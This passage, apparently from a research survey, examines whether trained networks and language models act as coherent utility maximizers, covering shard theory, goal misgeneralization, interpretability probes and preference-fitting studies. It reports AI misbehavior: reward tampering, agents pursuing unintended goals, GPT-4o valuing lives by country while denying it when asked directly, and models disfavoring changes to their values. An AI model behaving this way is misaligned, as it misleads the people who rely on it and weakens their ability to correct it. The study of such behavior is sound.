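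This is evidence against a strong, general drive to tamper with reward, but a model can choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering. Turner says researchers have no reliable test for that motive. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", the phrase may only mean doing the task well, or the model may be imitating text about AI systems. He nevertheless predicts that nobody will publish an example of ordinary reinforcement learning producing a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal.

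### From reinforced habits to shards

If reward strengthens many separate computations, a trained agent might contain many separate influences on its behavior. Pope and Turner developed this idea into shard theory, first as an account of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement and activated by certain contexts. When a friend's smile triggers a person's reward system, the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, become stronger. After many such events, the person has a "friendship" shard that affects their choices when friends are involved.

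Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who learns to like juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers reward, which strengthens a simple reflex to grab juice that is in front of the baby. The baby's brain is also learning to predict what it will see and feel, so it builds a rough model of the room. One day the baby turns around by chance, sees juice it had left there, and grabs it. The reward strengthens the baby's tendency to turn around when the model places juice behind it. Later, similar updates strengthen simple planning, in which the baby makes a movement if it predicts that the movement will bring juice into view.

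By this stage, the baby's behavior depends on where it believes the juice is. Pope and Turner expect most shards to become tied in this way to things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice or friends, rather than to reward or a particular sensation.

The same baby may also have shards for playing with toys and being near friendly adults. If juice and an adult are in different directions, the baby may start toward one, turn back toward the other and reach neither. This brings little reward, so learning tends to favor a process that settles on one plan. Pope and Turner call this process "bidding". An active shard makes plans that lead to its object more likely, in ways that worked in the past, and a shared planner turns the bids into one course of action. They estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Their theory therefore differs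 from one that divides a mind into several small rational agents, each with its own utility function.

The two descriptions can predict different behavior for the robot in the earlier example. Suppose it must choose between putting away some trash and watering a plant, and it knows that the color of the walls doesn't affect either result. A single fixed utility function over trash and plants implies the same trade-off in every room. On the shard description, the robot may choose the trash in a blue room and the plant in a white one, because blue walls help activate the computation that training strengthened in blue rooms.

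For this test to be fair, we have to decide in advance that wall color isn't part of the outcome, since otherwise an analyst can fit a utility function to either pattern. We also have to rule out that the robot treats the color as information, for example because trash in blue rooms used to be easier to reach. If the robot makes the same choice in both rooms, that is evidence only against the influence of wall color, because training in many rooms might have removed that influence but left the influence of other cues.

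### Objections to shard theory

An agent with separate influences on its behavior can still make consistent choices. One commenter asked how anyone could get from "trained agents have a variety of contextual influences" to "trained agents are not expected-utility maximizers" without answering the arguments for coherence. Training might strengthen a habit of checking whether a plan wastes resources, and an agent with that habit could behave consistently even though its other motives came from different parts of its training.

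Some defenders of shard theory accept much of this. One of them expects a wide range of shard-based agents to eventually become expected-utility maximizers, but considers this a fairly mild claim because the agent would be creating the utility function to judge its own decisions. On this view, a utility function could describe the finished agent well but explain little about how it came to have those values. It also wouldn't describe the agent accurately earlier, while people were training and testing it.

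One shard might also take over. Suppose a person has one shard for healthy living and another for candy. If the healthy-living shard leads her to avoid the street with the candy store, the candy shard is rarely active, so reward seldom strengthens it. In a simple model, she follows each shard with a probability proportional to e to the power of its strength. Two equally strong shards each prevail half the time, but if one gains 3 units while the other stays the same, the stronger one prevails 95 percent of the time. A critic who sympathizes with the theory expects agents to become more coherent in a way like this, but doesn't know whether shards would take control from each other or merge.

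Another commenter considered shard theory an improvement on both the maximizer picture and the picture of a "bag" of heuristics, but objected that it doesn't explain how reflexes like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" develop into shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other. This is roughly the question that people already had about AI systems as a whole, now applied to the parts inside them. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

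The harshest critics say that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". Many machine-learning researchers already assume that networks are collections of heuristics, and Pope and Turner give neither a precise definition of a shard nor a way to find one in a network. They also don't specify how the planner combines bids. Turner replies that "heuristics" usually suggests shallow statistical rules, whereas he means heuristics that interlock and gradually build up into intelligence. This distinguishes the two views but doesn't provide a way to identify a shard in a network's parameters.

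One of the theory's more ambitious claims is that people could learn to predict an agent's final values from its training, and then design training that produces good values. A critic who doubts this will be easy trained four copies of a small network to do the same kind of addition, with identical data but different random starting points. The networks ended up using different internal frequencies to calculate the answers. If the details of such a simple skill depend on the starting point, the details of an agent's values may too.

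Shard theory's account of human values also faces an objection from genetics. The theory attributes values mainly to learning, but twin studies suggest that many values, including political attitudes, are partly heritable. Its defenders answer that mathematical skill also appears to be heritable, although the genome probably doesn't contain mathematics. Genes may affect how particular parts of the brain learn, and so influence values without specifying them.

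Turner later explained in a comment that he had stopped writing about the theory because he had burned out and felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across. He also hadn't confirmed some basic suspicions, including that real systems develop several shards tied to different situations. He decided to look for experimental results instead, and he says he later found evidence for this suspicion in a network trained to solve mazes.

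### Agents that ran past the coin

That network came from an earlier study, Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its best-known experiment is the CoinRun test, which Ward and colleagues later used to illustrate their definition of intention. The agents trained on levels where running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. When the coin was placed elsewhere, they usually ran past it, though they still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters.

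Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. An agent that missed the coin because it forgot how to jump would instead show a failure of ability. They also found that placing the coin at random in as few as 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, because the agents then sometimes had to turn toward the coin to earn the reward.

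In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned reward by opening chests and needed a key for each chest. There were fewer keys than chests in training, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agents often kept collecting keys they could not use.

These experiments, now several years old and done on small networks, show that a network can perform well in training without learning the intended goal. They don't show whether shards or a utility function better describes the network, because an agent that values the right end of the level and an agent with a habit of running right regardless of the outcome would both run past the coin. Testing the agent on a level with the exit on the left and the coin in the middle would help to distinguish the two, provided the agent could recognize the exit.

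### A pull toward cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. While one network was being trained, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. In new mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. Turner and collaborators studied this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

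The researchers first tried to predict which way the mouse would go in mazes where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese if the walk there was short. It was also more likely to if the cheese was close in a straight line, even though walls blocked that route.

The influence of straight-line distance fits the shard description well. If utility depends only on reaching the cheese, reaching the corner and the number of steps, the straight-line distance to cheese behind a wall shouldn't matter. But the network might be using that distance as a rough guide to the length of the walk. It could then have stable preferences but estimate distances badly. The mouse's choices alone don't rule out this explanation, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

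Turner and his collaborators then examined the network's internal channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They found eleven channels that tracked the location of the cheese. Raising a single number in one of these channels often drew the mouse toward a place with no cheese. They also measured how the network's internal activity differed between the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted that difference as the network ran. The mouse then largely ignored the cheese but could still find its way to the corner.

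This was good evidence that the network had a pull toward cheese that researchers could weaken without removing its ability to navigate. Their control was only partial, because the edits worked better for some parts of the maze than for others and several channels carried overlapping information. A utility function with separate terms for cheese and the corner could also produce two pulls. The result therefore supports the idea of several influences more strongly than shard theory's account of how they form.

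### Networks that look ahead

Research on networks that play chess and Sokoban found more planning than the word "heuristics" suggests. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through many lines of play, but they tested the network without this search, so it had to propose a move after processing the position once.

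The network stores separate information for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues took positions with one clearly best line and replaced the information for a single square with information from a slightly different position. One of the squares that mattered most was the one where the player's piece would land two turns ahead. They also found components that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions of this kind.

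Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without an attached search program. They trained probes to read from the network, for each square, which direction the player would next arrive from and which way the player would next push a box off that square. Together, the readings formed a route, which developed as the network had more time to compute and seemed to grow both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

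Bush and colleagues then changed the network's internal activity to represent a different route, and the network often followed the new one. This makes it much harder to argue that the probes had only found a by-product of the network's real decision process. The network also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network of the same type sometimes walked in circles before starting a hard level, which gave it more steps to compute a solution. An observer who compared its moves with the shortest solution would count the circling as wasted effort, and most behavioral measures of goal-directedness would lower the network's score.

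Turner's original claim was about reward, and a network can plan toward chess moves or box positions without having reward as its goal. Shard theory also includes a planner, so its supporters can accept these results. But the more behavior they attribute to one planner with one aim, the closer their description comes to that of a maximizer, at least within a single game. The results show that ordinary training can produce the kind of mechanism the utility-maximizer description requires. Since the chess and Sokoban networks were each trained on one game with one way to win, they provide little evidence about whether a system trained on many tasks would have one aim or several.

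### A language model in a grid

Language models train on many tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioral tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open spaces to mazes with a single route between any two squares. The model could see the whole grid, so it didn't have to explore, and the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

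The model chose a best move less often as the grids became larger and had more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated a grid, reflected it or swapped the start and goal. This is evidence against the model relying on a habit tied to one direction, like the one that might explain the CoinRun agents' behavior.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another layout, one of two equally short routes passed over a useless key. The model picked it up 67.3 percent of the time and reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent in the same layout without a key.

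Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt. A shard theorist would expect something like this, because seeing a key would activate a tendency that was useful elsewhere. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have suspected that the key would turn out to be useful. Passing over the key also doesn't delay the model if the two routes are equally short.

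Behavior is especially hard to interpret when the model makes a mistake. Levine's delivery drone could have landed on the highway because its map was wrong or because it had a different destination. To separate these explanations in the grid, Arghal and colleagues tried to read the model's internal map. They trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, whether each square held the model, the goal, a wall or open space.

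The probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. It often placed the model and the goal near the right squares but not exactly on them, and it was worse at locating walls. On the 11-by-11 grids, the main probe was 75.7 percent accurate, compared with 39.1 percent for a simpler, linear probe. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75 to 60 percent, perhaps because its internal activity then represented the next move more than the layout.

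The researchers checked whether each move would have been a best move if the decoded map had been correct. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. If the map accurately captures how the model represented the grid, many of its mistakes came from errors about where things were and can be explained without supposing that it had a different goal.

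That figure needs some care because in an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so a careless move will often look right on a slightly inaccurate map. In the densest mazes, where only one move is right at each step, the decoded map accounted for 37.4 percent of the mistakes. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map (about 87 percent compared with 82.5, averaged over the grid sizes). Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations for the model and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more of its moves than the real grid. However, allowing more locations also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

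They also looked for plans by training a second probe to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier guesses to make later ones. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, which is low but well above the 0.1 percent expected from random guessing. A larger probe did no better overall, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the mazes themselves.

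A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the model used the map, the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activity in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. They call these tests preliminary and say that the causal link between the decoded maps and the model's behavior has yet to be established.

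In the maze and Sokoban networks, researchers changed a specific internal representation, and the behavior usually changed to match. The same test here would be to move the goal on the model's internal map without changing the text of the grid. If the model then took a sensible route to the new square, even when walls forced a detour, the map would be part of how it chooses its moves. If it also kept turning aside for useless keys, something other than the goal's location on that map would have to be causing those detours.

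## Tests of whether language models' choices fit a utility function

In the grid experiments, researchers gave a language model a goal and tested how well it pursued it. Other researchers have asked models thousands of times which of two outcomes they would prefer, and checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. In related experiments, researchers give a model some evidence and a choice whose payoffs depend on an uncertain fact, then check whether the model acts on its own estimate of the odds.

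### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

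A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated each outcome's utility as a number that varies randomly around an average. Under this Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

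Suppose a model picks a horse over a kayak 84 percent of the time, and an apartment in New York over a horse 84 percent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the kayak, the horse and the apartment have average utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The formula predicts that the model picks the apartment over the kayak about 98 percent of the time. If the model picks the apartment only 60 percent of the time, no set of average utilities with those variances fits all three percentages.

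A good fit therefore means that a single ranking, with some noise, describes the choices. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the Thurstonian model uses only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. Unlike Shah's function, which fits any behavior, the model can fit badly. Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit on comparisons they had left out of the fitting.

Bangkok's utility of 0.75 in the holiday example came from a choice between a certainty and a lottery. In the Thurstonian model, a large gap between two utilities means instead that the language model picks one outcome over the other very reliably. Someone who always takes $101 over $100 would get a large gap, although she wouldn't risk much for the extra dollar. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the fitted utilities predict choices between lotteries.

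### More consistent choices in larger models

The study covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from models with under a billion parameters to GPT-4o. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25 percent of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

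The researchers compared a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances of winning.

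Another test used 20 scenarios in which two starting states could each lead to a good or a bad end state. Larger models came closer to valuing each starting state by where it led. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that working hard lowered the chance of a promotion. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

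Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". All of this evidence concerns stated preferences, because the models never received or brought about the outcomes they chose. The researchers also found that simple probes could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and that the probes worked better in larger models. As with the probes in the grid experiment, this doesn't establish that the model uses the information when it chooses.

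Their most widely quotable result concerns the value of human lives. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. They report a ratio of roughly this size for GPT-4o, and add that the same model may deny favoring any country if someone asks it directly. We have two conflicting statements from GPT-4o, and neither tells us how it would divide ambulances between two cities.

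Mazeika and colleagues also described to the models futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models gave lower utilities to larger reversals, as Bostrom's argument about protecting one's goals would predict. They say this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist having their values changed.

### Option order and wording

A fitted utility function would mean little if it changed with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings, and labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of letters. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated passages of software engineering text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

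The order of the options had a larger effect. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better across many models.

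Answering "A" in both orders can reasonably be interpreted as indifference, but Thornley's preferential gaps would produce the same answers. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the car and $3,000, raising the amount to $3,100 should make it choose the money. If it kept answering "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,000 to $5,000, its preferences would be incomplete, or at least very coarse. The averaging step records both indifference and a gap as a tie, so the fitted utility function makes the preferences look complete in either case.

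The averaging also means a good fit is not enough by itself. A model that answered "A" to every question would split 50–50 on every pair, and a utility function that gave every outcome the same number would fit it perfectly. Measuring how decisive the models are, as Mazeika and colleagues did, guards against this. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes can also stay high despite many small changes, because swapping neighbors in a long ranking barely affects it.

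### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for inconsistencies in models' preferences when an option is replaced by a better or worse version of itself. For example, a model that prefers a decent generator to a bicycle should also prefer an excellent generator to that bicycle. They took statements from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. After human reviewers and another model checked the results, 100 of these seven-step "ladders" remained.

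They compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair, swapping the order of the options in half the trials. This gave seven win rates, one per step, for each pairing of a ladder with a statement. A model passed a pairing if the win rate never fell from one step to the next. On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time. Pass rates ranged from 10.1 percent for a model with no training beyond predicting text to 80.1 percent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

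The models could tell which of two versions on the same ladder was better, picking it 97.3 percent of the time on average. The step number also helped predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the researchers shuffled the step numbers. The inconsistency appeared when the models compared those versions with something else.

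This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to. A model fails the test if it makes a reversal at any of the six steps. If each step had an independent 8 percent chance of a reversal, a model would pass only about 61 percent of the time (0.92⁶), although most of its choices would follow one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles among outcomes drawn at random from a varied list, many of which are far apart in the ranking. Ajayi and colleagues compared slightly different versions of the same outcome, which are much easier to put in the wrong order. One ranking can summarize choices over a varied list but fail to predict the choices when someone slightly improves an item on it.

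Random variation between answers probably explains only some of the reversals. Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling randomness to zero and report that most win rates were near 0 or 1. A model could therefore choose an outcome almost every time but almost never choose the improved version.

The pass rate can also be too high, because a constant win rate counts as a pass. A model that always answered "A" would have a 50 percent win rate at every step and pass every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend, 58 percent. Some of its passes may have come from comparisons where the other statement was so much better or worse that improving the outcome made no difference to its choice.

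The two studies disagree more clearly about model size. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model passed.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that Mazeika and colleagues had also tested, passed 60 percent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. Reasoning helped most in the GPT-5.4 family, while GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

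They also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. Only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom, so this is weak evidence. They acknowledge that some adjacent steps may have been too similar for a model to distinguish.

### Contracts that can lose money

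In the experiments described so far, the model's answer had no consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model had to estimate its chance of success. A model that accepted earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't.

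Every model was overconfident. If a model estimates its chance of success at 90 percent, that estimate implies an average profit of 80 cents, but if its actual chance is 50 percent, the average profit is zero. The models' decisions were nevertheless consistent with their estimates. Barkan and colleagues found the estimate above which a model tended to accept, for each amount of money it had won or lost so far, and nearly all of its decisions followed that threshold.

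They then worked out a utility function for money. At the threshold p, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its profit so far. Set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, and suppose the threshold is 80 percent when w is 0. Then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −4. Losing the first dollar matters four times as much to this model as winning one.

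Barkan and colleagues found that every model's utility rose with profit, as it should for a rational decision-maker. But their equation guarantees this. Rearranging it gives

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p) / p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1)),

so if one extra dollar adds utility, every other dollar does too, for any threshold between 0 and 1. The informative result is that the models had fairly reliable thresholds. Even that may partly reflect the format, since the models wrote their estimate and their decision in the same reply, with the estimate first.

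Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the offers and its profits had risen, although its estimates had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed around zero. Barkan and colleagues attribute the drop in Sonnet's acceptances to strong risk aversion. The prompt could also explain the drop, because it told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to be more careful after a failure.

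In this experiment, the model makes choices in a task whose results affect what it faces next. The experiment provides little evidence about goals pursued over time, because the model could decide each contract separately and the prompt supplied the goal of maximizing profit. The prompt also told the model it was a software contractor, so a model only playing that part well would produce the same data.

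### One belief behind sixteen answers

An expected-utility maximizer needs beliefs as well as utilities. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief. The cases involved patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

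Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Several of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one version, for example, the model had to recommend a kidney test if the chance of disease was at least 20 percent. In another, missing a case was four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. In a third, the model could take a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. Someone who maximizes expected value would recommend the test or take the bet in all three versions if the probability of disease was at least 20 percent.

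Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For decisions, they assumed that

logit P(act) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). The constants α and β set the threshold and how sharply behavior changes around it. If the threshold is 20 percent and β is 2, a model that believes there is a 30 percent chance of disease recommends the test about 75 percent of the time. The equation allows for noise, but it requires a stronger belief to make the action more likely.

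For the most capable of the nine models, Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions from probability reports, or the reverse, well enough to rank between 80 and 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Allowing a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The method also worked when the subject area and the way of describing the payoffs were both new. For the best models, one reported probability had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

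Less capable models were more affected by the wording. When the prompt described the choice as a bet, they often needed a stronger belief before they acted. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined for it. Smolin and Wilder don't call the effect irrational, because it could reflect risk aversion.

These results are strong evidence that a capable model's decisions in one-off tasks follow a consistent estimate of the facts. They are much weaker evidence that the model has a utility function of its own, because 12 of the 13 decision prompts stated the payoffs or the threshold. The other prompt left the model to judge when to act. A hospital's risk calculator for kidney disease with an adjustable threshold could show the same consistency, and that would not suggest the calculator had preferences of its own.

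The belief also depended partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had already written. A model playing a character could give equally consistent answers, and in Werewolf the model answered as a player with an assigned role. To separate the model's estimate from a character's, researchers could ask it to answer as an unusually anxious doctor and see whether its decisions followed the doctor's estimates.

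### Teaching a model to act on its beliefs

Small models often act against their own estimates, even in simple cases. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six of them descriptions of real cases, such as a student who had passed none of her courses and might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, the model should intervene whenever the chance of dropping out exceeds

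100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1 percent.

A model contradicts itself if it estimates a 30 percent chance that the student will drop out and does nothing. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Their estimates also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, although the costs are not evidence of whether the student will drop out.

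Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models. Each training example paired the model's own earlier estimate with the action that minimized expected cost under that estimate. The examples did not include whether the student had dropped out, so the models could learn to follow their estimates without learning to make better ones. After fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning, three of the larger models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 percent of cases with familiar kinds of payoff description.

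The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new descriptions of the payoffs. Models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of cases on classes of description that weren't in their training data. Three models trained with written reasoning did worse on those descriptions than the original models did when prompted to reason. Evidently, some of what the models learned was how to handle particular formats.

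In a further test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence. The correct response was to say which cost was missing and make no decision. Before fine-tuning, models answering without reasoning identified what was missing in 11 to 43 percent of cases. After fine-tuning, five of the six models did so in at least 93 percent of cases. Passing cases with complete information to a separately trained copy of the model gave the most accurate decisions overall for five of the six.

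A person who cared about the student could have supplied the missing cost from their own values, but this training rewards models for not doing so. The fine-tuned models come close to maximizing expected utility for whatever costs the prompt gives, and a new prompt can reverse those costs. They have learned a procedure for making choices in a task, which a model can apply to any character's priorities. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's claim that training can remove wasteful inconsistencies, but the training did not give the models a fixed terminal goal.

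Fine-tuning can also change a model's stated preferences among outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

### Answers given in character

Ajayi and colleagues describe a view, associated with the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, that a language model has no single identity and can take on any of a vast number of characters. Training makes a helpful assistant the usual one. When a researcher asks a model whether it would rather have a kayak or a horse, the model may answer as such an assistant would, without having a preference of its own.

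Mazeika and colleagues' own method provides evidence for this possibility. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician, asked it about policies, and fitted utilities to its answers as before. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. With the same parameters, the model expressed very different preferences depending on the name in the prompt. The model also played the members of the simulated citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data.

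A model playing a consistent character would produce much of the data that Mazeika and colleagues collected. Role-play could also explain their finding that larger models' utilities resemble each other, since the models learned from overlapping text and a better imitator would play a similar assistant more faithfully. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a curve typical of human choices, as one would expect from a model that had learned to answer like a person. The researchers' checks for the effects of wording don't rule out role-play, because none of the variations gave the model a different character.

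The reversals that Ajayi and colleagues found are harder to explain as a model playing one character well, because a character with settled tastes would also choose the better generator. The wording of each comparison may instead trigger a different response, much like the context-dependent influences in shard theory. However, a model playing a single character carelessly could produce the same reversals.

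The preferences matter even if they belong to a character. Ajayi and colleagues cite research suggesting that characters correspond to stable patterns inside the network and affect many kinds of behavior. People also deploy the assistant character, and an assistant that valued some lives above others could do harm whether or not we attribute its values to the underlying model.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the role changes. Researchers could estimate GPT-4o's trade-offs between countries while it answered as an assistant, an accountant and a novelist, then have it distribute a relief budget in each role without asking about its preferences. If the trade-offs changed with the role, they would be part of the characters GPT-4o was playing. If the same trade-offs appeared in all three roles and also determined how it spent the money, role-play would be a much less convincing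 explanation.

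## Whether language models pursue one goal across repeated and long runs

Utilities fitted to a model's answers to thousands of short questions don't show whether the model would pursue one goal throughout a long task, or the same goal if it started the task again. A model with one wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. If its failures differ from run to run, a single goal is a poor explanation of them.

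### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Suppose we ask two models the same four questions many times. Each question has options A to D, and the correct answer is always A. The first model always gets three questions right and always answers B on the fourth. The second answers each question correctly 75 percent of the time, and its wrong answers are split evenly among B, C and D. Both models are wrong a quarter of the time.

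To tell them apart, we write each answer as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. An answer's error is its squared distance from the correct row (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. The average error on a question then splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias² is the squared distance from the model's average row to the correct row, and variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to that average row. On the fourth question, the first model's average row is (0, 1, 0, 0), so its bias² is 2 and its variance is 0. The second model's average row is (0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083) on every question, so its bias² is 0.25² + 3 × 0.083² = 0.083. A quarter of its answers are wrong, each with a squared error of 2, so its average error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Subtracting the bias² leaves a variance of 0.417.

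*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. The first model's error-incoherence is 0/2 = 0, and the second's is 1.67/2 = 0.83. Because the measure is a share of the error, a model can make fewer mistakes than another and still have higher error-incoherence. Error-incoherence also differs from the incoherence in coherence arguments. An agent with circular preferences about fruit might make the same losing trade every time, and its error-incoherence would be 0.

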